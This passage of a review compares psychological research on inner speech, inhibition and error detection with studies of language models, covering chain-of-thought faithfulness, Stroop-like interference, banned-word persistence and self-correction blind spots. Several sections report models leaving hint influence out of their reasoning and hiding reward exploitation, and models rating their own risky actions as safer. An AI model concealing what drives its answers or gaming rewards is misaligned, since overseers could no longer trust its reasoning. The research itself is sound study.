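Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked the same question of two much more recent models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict its final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They also stopped the model partway and made it answer, and had a second language model judge whether the unfinished text had reached a conclusion. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, well before the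 text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved, with zero meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions some of that model's text lagged behind its internal state. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. These results fit the prediction from human research that self-talk adds little to practised tasks. But the model's architecture would also lead us to expect them, because recalling a fact takes few serial steps, so they do not favour the human account.

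### Is the text a complete report?

A chain of thought can determine an answer and still leave out something that influenced it. In the standard test for such omissions, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with an added hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of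 the time.

Young repeated the design with 12 models whose weights are publicly available and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases, and model size was a weak predictor of this rate. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In a second scoring, a keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, and three other models judged the remaining cases.

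| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

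Nearly all the chains seem to have mentioned the professor's opinion, but Claude judged that only about half presented it as a basis for the answer, so the result depends heavily on the scoring. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, 74.8% in Young's and 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, and the judges differed. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that such a rate is not an objective property of a model. Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the hint's influence only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1.

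Even a fixed scoring method can mislead. Young counted every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint, but a model may sometimes switch on a second attempt anyway, and then it has no influence to report. The choice of text also matters, since a rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A user who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of them.

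Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, since no short text can list everything that influenced a large parallel computation. They tested three small models and sampled many chains of thought for each question. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints in metadata or visual marks, more samples made little difference. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, reasoning that a truly unfaithful model would omit the hint however many chains were sampled. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would also mention it at least once in 16 chains about 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone monitoring that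 model would normally read only one chain, and would usually not see the hint mentioned.

Their other argument is stronger. They measured how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the chain of thought, and found that some of it does even when the text never mentions the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to recall facts in favour of C, which might then lead it to answer C. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that sentences in a chain of thought are there to help solve the problem, which mentioning the hint may not do. A chain of thought can therefore contribute to the answer while leaving out something else that influenced it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions without artificial hints, though less of it in reasoning models.

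### Does reasoning text become abbreviated?

Vygotsky expected inner speech to be condensed, but Gaskin points out that models learn from written text, most of it by adults, which is much less condensed. Gaskin cites an estimate that inner speech, written out in full, would run to about 4,000 words a minute.

Training has often made reasoning text longer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that write tens or even hundreds of times as much as non-reasoning models on trivial problems, for little gain in accuracy. Some keep reasoning after being told to answer directly. This is less surprising for a model than it would be for a person, because rewarding correct answers does not by itself favour brevity.

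Some evidence points the other way. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that the best length for a chain of thought falls as models become more capable. This need not mean that the sentences become more condensed. If every written step risks an error, a model that can do more in each pass will do better with fewer steps. *Thinker* (2025), which comes closer to Vygotsky's idea, describes training a small model to answer quickly, check the answer, reason at length if it was wrong, and then summarise the reasoning. Without the summaries, the accuracy of the quick answers on mathematics problems fell from 26.75% to 24.84%. Practice in condensing its reasoning may have helped the model to do without it. But the summaries were also extra training on short solutions, which could explain such a small difference.

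Length is a poor measure of what Vygotsky had in mind, which included the personal associations of words. Paraphrasing a model's reasoning can test for such private meanings, because rewording it in ordinary language should remove them and lower accuracy if the model relies on them. Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. Their model predates the reinforcement learning that now produces long chains of thought, so the test needs repeating on newer models.

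If private meanings did appear, the cause might still differ from the human one, which Vygotsky thought was familiarity with the topic. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model could come to encode information in its phrasing if training rewarded correct answers while implicitly penalising length. If familiarity is the cause, reasoning should shrink most on the kinds of problem the model has practised, even when nothing in training penalises length. If the length penalty is the cause, removing it should stop the shrinking, however familiar the problems are.

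## Do models fail to hold back a response in the way people do?

People in the go/no-go experiment pressed by mistake more often when they had to repeat a word, which suggests that self-talk helps them hold back a response. A language model can write to itself at length, but it may still produce a strong response that its instructions rule out. Researchers have rewritten several of psychology's standard tests of inhibitory control as text, but the human tests depend heavily on speed and the text versions have no time limit.

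### Four tests of inhibitory control

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word. The word matches the ink on congruent trials and spells a different colour on incongruent ones. People are so practised at reading that the word tends to come to mind first, which slows them down on incongruent trials and sometimes makes them say the word instead of the ink colour.

In the flanker task, people respond to the middle item in a row and ignore its neighbours. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which X and C require one key and B and V another. The neighbours call for the same key as the middle letter in "XXCXX" but the other key in "BBCBB". People get about 93% to 96% of the conflicting rows right, so human studies mostly analyse how much longer people take on those rows.

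In the go/no-go task, people must withhold a response after a no-go signal, and pressing anyway is a false alarm. In the stop-signal task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal appears just after the arrow, when they are already preparing to press.

### Stopping as a race

A person who stops in time produces no response to measure, so psychologists have to infer how long stopping takes. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, describe the standard method, which treats each trial as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process and the stop signal starts a "stop" process. A response escapes when the go process finishes first:

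go time < stop-signal delay + stopping time

Suppose someone's go times follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and stopping takes 200 milliseconds. These numbers are invented, but *Is there an inhibitory-response-control system in the rat?* gives a typical stopping time of a few hundred milliseconds. If the stop signal comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow, the stop process finishes at 450 milliseconds. About 31% of go times are shorter than that, and in those cases the person responds despite the signal.

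| Stop-signal delay (ms) | Stop process finishes (ms) | Responses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 | 16% |
| 250 | 450 | 31% |
| 300 | 500 | 50% |

Experimenters calculate the stopping time from the share of responses that escape. If 31% escape at a delay of 250 milliseconds, the stop process must finish at the time by which the fastest 31% of go responses have occurred. In 200 go trials, that is the time of the 62nd fastest response, about 450 milliseconds. Subtracting the delay gives a stopping time of 200 milliseconds, and the other rows of the table give the same result. The method assumes that the go and stop processes do not affect each other. This is only approximately true, since *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* found that stopping depends partly on how easily people can tell the go signals apart.

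Suppose that a language model receives the same trial as text, with a left arrow and then a stop signal "250 milliseconds later", and that it answers "press" on 31% of runs. The stop signal was in the prompt before the model began to compute its answer, so there was no movement under way to cancel. The only time the method can use is how long the computer takes to reply. If every reply takes 2,000 milliseconds, the method gives a stopping time of 2,000 − 250 = 1,750 milliseconds. Changing the prompt to "300 milliseconds later" lowers this to 1,700 milliseconds, and running the original prompt on a computer twice as fast lowers it to 750, even if the model's answers don't change. The result therefore depends on the hardware and a number in the prompt, and doesn't measure stopping.

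Interrupting a model partway through a long reply does not create a race inside it either. The software may stop requesting tokens, so the model computes nothing more, or it may add the stop instruction to the text the model uses to compute its next token.

People do make one kind of error that a model could also make. They sometimes respond even when the stop signal appears at the same time as the arrow, which should leave them plenty of time to stop. Verbruggen and colleagues call these errors trigger failures, because the stop process seems not to have started. If a model answers "press" when the stop signal is in its prompt, its error is more like a trigger failure than like an error in which the stop process started but finished too late.

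*Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* also applies the race model to the go/no-go task. In that model, some human false alarms are fast presses that the stop process was too late to prevent. A text version of the task with no time pressure cannot produce errors of that kind.

### How models do on the text versions

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. Those data came from more than 500 people for each of the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks. In the models' Stroop task, a written colour label replaced the ink. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The last column of the table covers the nine models with at least 27 billion weights.

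| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors on incongruent trials | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Flanker: extra errors on incongruent trials | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.9 points |
| Go/no-go: false alarms | 21.4% | 25.4% | 0% |

Most of the models' Stroop errors were the expected kind, in which they answered with the word itself. They did this on 37.6% of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2% for people. But a model that ignored the instruction and always answered with the word would be right on every congruent trial and wrong on every incongruent one. The averages would therefore look much the same if nearly two in five models always did this, or if every model did it on nearly two in five incongruent trials, and only the second pattern resembles a person who knows the rule and sometimes slips.

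The large models' Stroop results were close to people's. Their interference exceeded people's by 4.3 points (95% interval −3.1 to 14.2), and only three of the nine models showed more than people did. Nine models from six families are a small sample, and interference did not fall reliably with size across all the models. Still, the high average for the 54 models does not describe the larger ones well.

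The flanker average, by contrast, makes interference look too small. Only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance on congruent rows, and a model that guesses on every trial shows no interference. Among those 18, conflict raised the error rate by 31.9 percentage points more than it did in people.

In the go/no-go task, the overall false-alarm rates of models and people did not differ reliably. But the nine large models made no false alarms, so the other 45 must have averaged about 30%, and the overall rate resembles that of people only because it averages two groups that both differ from them. People had to respond quickly, whereas the models only had to apply a rule to a colour word, so the large models' perfect score is not evidence of exceptional self-control. Testing people on the text versions would have shown how much of the difference comes from the task, but Hou and colleagues did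 not do this.

They also tested whether performance on one task predicts performance on related ones, as it should if the tasks draw on a common ability. Grouping the tasks by their origin in psychology, with Stroop, flanker and go/no-go together under cognitive control, did not predict the scores of new model families reliably better than random groups of the same size. About 15% of random groupings did at least as well. A model's Stroop score is therefore weak evidence about its inhibitory control in general.

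Hou and colleagues tested only models with public weights. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested closed models with a version of the implicit association test, in which people sort words into paired categories and find the task harder when a pairing goes against a stereotype. When the pairings of gender and career went against the stereotype, Claude Sonnet 4's probability of sorting correctly fell by 8.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.7. GPT-5 showed almost no effect. Newer models have replaced all three, but the differences among them show that interference is not a fixed property of language models.

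### Learned word statistics as an explanation

A model could show Stroop interference only because some words usually go together in its training text. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave words new meanings in the prompt and measured how much their ordinary meanings interfered. In 11 models, interference increased with the strength of the ordinary meaning, by 0.086 nats for each additional nat in its favour (a nat is a unit of log-probability, equal to a factor of about 2.7 in probability). Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 nats across the models.

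The learned-statistics explanation predicts this pattern, but so does the human one, in which a more practised response is harder to hold back, so the results don't favour either explanation. They show that interference in a model can occur without a separate inhibitory process failing. The ordinary meaning and the new definition both affect the next-token probabilities, and sometimes the ordinary meaning has the larger effect.

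Another difference is that a person can take longer over an incongruent trial and still get it right, while a model that must answer at once can't. Interference therefore has to appear in the model's answers or their probabilities. Only three of the 54 models in *CogBattery* wrote out their reasoning before answering.

### Two older results

In two earlier studies, models appeared to have very poor inhibitory control. In 2025, de Langis and colleagues tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families on the letter version of the flanker task. They gave each model 32 rows of letters in 30 prompt formats and had it answer without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy was nearly perfect on congruent rows and about 40% to 60% on incongruent ones.

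With two possible answers, random guessing would score about 50%. If the neighbours had completely determined the response, accuracy would have been near zero. A model that recognised both letters in "BBCBB" but couldn't tell which was in the middle might pick one at random and score about 50%. It would still be right on every congruent row, where both letters require the same key. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had trouble with the idea of the centre. The models may also have had trouble locating a single letter, because a token can contain several, and that difficulty has nothing to do with inhibition.

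The same study used a card-sorting task in which the rule changed without warning. The models applied an old rule on 31% to 50% of trials, and did so no less often as they received more feedback on the new one. Gemma 2 9B was correct on 27% of trials, used the old rule on 36% and made other errors on 36%, which is roughly what it would get by choosing among the three sorting rules at random. Its use of the old rule may therefore not reflect a failure to drop a habit.

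The other study, *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024), adapted an experiment in which an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in box A, then hides it in box B while an infant watches. Infants of about 8 to 12 months often still search in box A. The study gave models a series of two-option questions whose correct answer was always A, followed by one whose correct answer was B. It reported a drop in accuracy of up to 83.3% and compared the models' inhibitory control to that of infants.

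The 83.3% drop is relative. With 25 examples, Llama3-8b's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 36% to 6%. But 36% is already below chance, so the model was hardly suppressing answers it knew. Its fall from 92% to 62% on common-sense questions is better evidence. The larger Llama3-70b fell only from 92% to 90% on those questions, and Qwen1.5-7b improved from 86% to 92% on the mathematics questions.

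The design also doesn't distinguish a preference for A from a loss of ability. The correct answer to the final question was always B, so anything that made the model choose A more often lowered its score. In signal detection terms, the examples may have shifted the model's criterion without reducing its sensitivity. Including final questions whose correct answer was A would have separated the two. The model could also reasonably infer from 25 examples with the answer A that the next answer would be A, whereas the infant has just seen the toy go into box B.

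### Stopping when the reason is hard to see

Current models still often fail to stop in longer tasks, where they have to work out for themselves that they should. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on multi-stage data analyses. At some points the requirements for the next stage had not been met and the agent should have stopped (no-go), while at others it should have continued (go). Even when the agents were told that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that continuing without the requirements would earn no credit, 12 of the 13 stopped correctly at fewer than half of the no-go points.

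OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the exception. The instruction raised its accuracy at no-go points from 23% to 79% but lowered its accuracy at go points from 82% to 67%. The loss shows that it became more willing to stop in general, which explains only part of the improvement at no-go points. If every error at a go point was an unnecessary stop, its false-alarm rate rose from 18% to 33% and its sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.2 to about 1.2. The agent could hardly distinguish the two situations under the original instructions, and the new ones may have led it to check the requirements.

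A different prompt stated the rules about requirements but did not define completion. It raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy at no-go points by 25 percentage points, to 44%, with little change at go points. It lowered Astra's accuracy at go points by 42 percentage points, with an uncertain gain of 12 percentage points at no-go points. People in a go/no-go task know immediately which signal they have seen but have trouble holding back the press. These agents may instead have failed to recognise a reason to stop.

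### White bears in people

Inhibitory control also applies to thoughts. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear and found that they thought of it more often afterwards. Wegner later explained such results with ironic process theory, which proposes that an effortful process searches for other things to think about while an automatic one monitors for the unwanted thought. When stress or another task takes up mental capacity, the first process falters but the second continues, which brings the unwanted thought to mind.

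The theory predicts that people suppressing a thought under mental load should have it more often than people trying to concentrate on it. It also predicts rebound, meaning that after suppression the thought should return more often than if they had never suppressed it. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies to test both predictions, and included only studies whose comparison group had to concentrate on the thought.

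Without load, people who were suppressing the thought had it less often, or less readily, than those concentrating on it, by 1.38 standard deviations. Under load, the people suppressing it had it more often or more readily, by 0.34 standard deviations, as the theory predicts. Rebound was only 0.19 standard deviations, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to be published when they find large effects.

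The evidence supports an ironic effect under load better than it supports rebound. Niczyporuk (2025) notes in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* that the effect was the opposite of rebound in 46% of the cases that Wang and colleagues analysed. In a different procedure, people learn pairs of words and then try not to think of the second word when shown the first. They later remember the suppressed words less well than words they had neither practised nor suppressed.

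Even the effect under load may have another cause. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* points out that the added tasks make people switch between tasks, which could itself interrupt suppression. *Taming the white bear* describes an alternative account of rebound, in which the instructions and the effort to suppress the thought repeatedly bring it to mind.

### Why a banned word should persist in a model

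That last explanation applies even more directly to a language model. The prompt "do not mention sheep" contains the word "sheep". The model can still use the activations at that word when it processes later tokens, and the words "do not" don't remove them. A model also learns in pretraining that a word is more likely to appear if it has just appeared. A banned word should therefore keep influencing the model even if no process monitors for it.

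This explanation and ironic process theory both predict that a banned word will be more active than one that never appeared. They disagree about whether a ban makes the word more active than a plain mention does. Ironic process theory predicts that it will under load. If the effect comes from naming the word, a ban should make it no more active than a mention does, and the effect should fade as other text intervenes. An experiment to distinguish these explanations needs to compare a ban, a mention and no mention.

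*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reported ironic rebound in language models. The researchers told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of filler text as a "load", and measured the word's surprisal. They defined rebound as the word being less surprising than in the same kind of prompt with the longest filler. On that measure, eight of the nine models showed clear rebound, while GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none.

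However, any recently named word would probably be less surprising than one named a thousand tokens earlier, whether or not the prompt had banned it. Mann and colleagues' neutral condition omitted the whole instruction, including the word itself, so it cannot separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of mentioning "sheep".

The effect of load doesn't clearly support the theory either. Mann and colleagues conclude that longer filler intensifies rebound, but in their summary of the eight models, the effect fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the load range. This fits a recently mentioned word losing influence with distance better than it fits a suppression process failing under load. They also switched off individual attention heads (the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens) in one Llama model, and found that some heads raised the probability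 of the banned word while others lowered it. This helps locate the effect, but ordinary copying from the prompt could also explain the heads that raised the word's probability.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) included the missing comparison in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe a scene, such as an arctic environment. In some prompts they told it to include a white bear, in some they told it not to mention one, and in some they said nothing about bears. They then trained probes to recover the concept from the activations. Halfway through the network, the average probe score at the words associated with the concept was 0.90 for a mentioned concept, 0.83 for a suppressed one and 0.26 for an absent one.

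This is the order we would expect from naming alone. When prompts banned a description of the concept instead of its name, the scores again fell between those for mentioned and absent concepts in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Ramnauth and Scassellati see this as evidence that the persistence isn't due only to repeating the word. That is reasonable, but a description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" also brings the concept into the prompt, so the result does not require a monitoring process.

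In a few early layers, the suppressed concept scored higher than the mentioned one. The difference was largest when the probe read only the last token, where the suppressed concept scored 0.67 and the mentioned one scored 0.37. The wording may explain this, because the example ban ends with "white bear" while the example mention ends with "in the description", so the last token is closer to the concept in the ban.

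The model's outputs provide even less evidence of an ironic effect. Descriptions written under a ban were slightly more similar in meaning to the banned concept than descriptions written without one (0.285 compared with 0.273). But when the ban was on something unrelated, such as flowers, similarity to the original concept was even higher (0.297). Compared with an unrelated ban, then, a ban on white bears seems to have moved the text away from white bears. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Ramnauth and Scassellati removed outputs that broke the ban but kept outputs that named the concept in the other conditions.

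That removal also makes it hard to tell how well the model obeyed. They report that it never named a banned concept, compared with 10% of the time when the prompt did not mention the concept. But they analysed only 375 of the 408 outputs written under the ban. If the other 33 all named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, and the ban had little effect.

### Telling a model what to think about

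A model can also have a word active internally without writing anything related to it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. Lindsey measured how closely the model's activations matched the pattern for that word as it wrote.

The match was stronger after "think" than after "don't think" in every model. In most models it was higher than for unrelated words even after "don't think", again as expected from naming the word. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling it to. But sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none. So the activations depended on what the prompt asked for, as well as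 on whether it named the word and contained a "don't".

Lindsey describes this as a limited ability to control internal states, and notes that it may not require introspection. The model may be using many of the same mechanisms it would use to write about the word. In older Claude models, the word's representation was still active in the final layer, where it could affect the output. In newer ones such as Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline by that layer. A model can therefore keep a word out of its answer while still representing it internally. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that reasoning models follow rules about wording less often in their reasoning than in their answers.

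None of these experiments imposed load in Wegner's sense, which in people takes effort away from the search for other thoughts. Filler text mainly puts distance between the ban and the answer. A closer equivalent would be a difficult second task for the model to do while writing each word. The prompts would also have to place the banned word and the mentioned word at the same distance from the answer. If the banned word became more active than the mentioned one only when the second task was hard, naming alone would not explain the difference.

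## Do models notice their own mistakes?

People who fail to hold back a wrong response often notice straight away and correct it. Language models sometimes do the same, writing "Wait, that's not right" and changing the answer. But they also leave errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's. Similarly, people judge an argument more strictly when they think someone else made it.

### How people catch their errors

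The psychologist Willem Levelt studied self-correction in the 1980s by asking people to describe patterns of coloured dots. A speaker might say "a v–, a horizontal line", breaking off after the first sound of "vertical". The speaker stops too soon to be reacting to the sound of the mistake, so Levelt concluded that people check the words they have planned as well as the words they have spoken. In his theory, they do both with the system they use to understand other people's speech. Levelt's speakers corrected fewer than half of the colours they named wrongly. In 2011 Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz challenged the role of comprehension. They found that among people with aphasia, error detection correlated with skill in producing words rather than in understanding them. They proposed that competition between words during planning signals a likely error.

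Patrick Rabbitt found in 1966 that people doing key-pressing tasks correct a wrong press faster than they normally respond to a new signal. They also tend to respond more slowly on the next trial. Psychologists often interpret this slowing as caution, but Wim Notebaert and colleagues found in 2009 that people also slow down after correct responses when those are rare, so surprise may explain some of the slowing. A language model runs each token through the same number of layers, so it can't slow down the way people do, though it could write more after an error.

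People can also register an error without being aware of it. In *Pupil dilation as a physiological marker of metacognitive processes*, Lenzoni, Horngacher and colleagues describe one brain signal linked to unconscious error processing and another to awareness of the error. In their own experiment with 60 young adults, pupils widened more after errors people noticed than after errors they missed.

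Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2017 that confidence is an inference about one's own performance. If confidence came from exactly the evidence that decided a choice between two options, it could never fall below 50%, because that evidence favoured the chosen option. People could then never tell that they had just made a mistake unless new evidence arrived. In Fleming and Daw's model, the choice and the confidence judgement use separate but related samples of evidence:

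confidence = P(the choice was correct, given the judge's evidence and the choice made)

Confidence can fall below 50% when the judge's evidence points against the choice. The choice also indicates what the other sample of evidence was like, so it can be reasonable for people to become more confident in an option because they chose it.

### Stricter with other people's arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve short reasoning problems and justify their answers. The participants then evaluated arguments that other people had supposedly given for different answers. On one problem, the argument was actually the participant's own, and the researchers told the participant that they had earlier given a different answer. Among those who did not notice the swap, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument.

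They rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones, so they were not simply dismissing other people's views. But some may have rejected the argument to defend the answer they had supposedly given themselves.

If models share this tendency, they should be more critical of an error when someone else appears to have made it. Levelt's theory doesn't predict this, because in that theory people check their own speech and other people's with the same system. Training could instead explain such a pattern. A chat model learns to respond to what users write and to continue replies that seldom contain a correction, so it might correct a user's error but continue from the same error in its own reply, regardless of how it represents the author. In people, the effect depends on who they believe made the argument, so if models share the tendency, telling a model who wrote a text should be enough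 to change its judgement. If training on conversations is the cause, the text's position in the conversation should matter more than what the model is told about its author.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. A wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an inserted reasoning error, and 448 problems with genuine errors from earlier model solutions. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right answer and calculated:

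blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A small reasoning model derived from Llama answered 90.6% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 49%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5% over all three sets. These models often knew enough to correct the error, because they did so when it came from the user.

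That result agrees with the prediction, but the two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. A model is expected to respond to a user's message that ends in a wrong answer, but it can simply end its own reply once the reply contains an answer, as it did in Tsui's 1 + 1 example. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of conversational role, and therefore makes claims only about conversational role.

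The inserted errors were also not mistakes that the tested model had made. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In many of the remaining cases, the model may not have known the right answer, in which case presenting the error as the user's would not help. The 64.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many real mistakes a model would catch if it reread its work as someone else's.

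Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. The blind spot therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained, which favours the rival explanation.

### Why "Wait" works

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. The table compares accuracy without the word, with it, and in a reasoning version of the same model.

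| Model | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

When a model writes "Wait", it looks like verbal self-regulation, an instruction to itself to stop and check. The word could also cue a familiar pattern, because in written text the words after "Wait" often correct the words before it. Tsui counted such correction markers, including "But", "However" and "Hmm", in instruction-tuning data. In five datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none and 95% contained at most one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training a Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. The test problems were mathematical but more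 than 98% of the training examples were not, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

"But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait". Neither word is an instruction to check, so their effect favours the cue explanation. The two explanations overlap, though, because a language model also learns what instructions mean from text. An unusual phrase with the same meaning as "Wait", such as "I ought to inspect the line above", would help to separate them. If it worked as well as "Wait", the meaning would matter too, not just the familiar pattern. The experiment also needs a control like the tapping condition in studies of inner speech, such as adding "Also", because any added word stops the model from ending its reply.

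At least in two small models, "Wait" does not seem to work by making the model's own error look like someone else's. Tsui found that the models' activations differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or in their own reply, and that shifting them towards the pattern for user errors made the models correct more errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction.

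A word that prompts a model to fix wrong answers might also prompt it to abandon right ones. The benchmark can't test this because every item contains an error.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They use a number ρ to describe whether a small disturbance in the activations grows or fades as the model writes, and argue that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" then restores correction if κ, the relative size of its effect on the activations, satisfies:

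κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

κ lies between 0 and 1 by definition, but the threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1. At ρ = 1.5, for instance, it is −0.2. Any word that affects the activations at all would then pass, so the theory cannot explain why "Wait" works better than "However". The proof also derives an inequality with κ below the threshold, then asserts the opposite one. It treats the model's own error as a disturbance in the activations and the user's error as text, whereas Tsui inserted both as text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within about 3%, but a close fit does not make the derivation valid. Their account also does not settle whether "Wait" is an instruction or a cue.

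### Labels and positions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of authorship labels and position in the conversation separately. Ten models rated how correct or how risky an action was, such as a change to a program. They tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model that the action was its own had little effect. The human explanation predicts the opposite, since a label was enough to change people's judgements.

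The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and often weak or absent when another model had written the text in its turn. Something about a model's own text therefore matters in addition to its position, so training on conversations does not fully explain the bias. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably reduce it. Developers can avoid much of the bias by having the model review the action in a new conversation.

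Labeling an argument as the model's own did make a difference in *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, a model that had answered correctly was shown one of these arguments, either with no author named or with a note that the model itself had written it earlier. The note made every model more likely to switch to the wrong answer, by 7.1 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 switched 23.4% of the time without the note and 30.4% with it.

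This is the closest counterpart to the experiment by Trouche and colleagues. In both experiments, an argument drew less criticism when it was labelled as the reader's own. But the note also stated that the model had once argued for a different answer to the same question. A model could reasonably treat that as evidence about the answer, without being any less critical of the argument. All the arguments were for wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the note made models worse at judging arguments or just more willing to accept them. Trouche and colleagues could tell the difference because some of their participants' arguments were valid.

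### Keeping an answer and giving it up

Models can also give too much weight to an answer they have already given. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy and let it answer again. The prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The main results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

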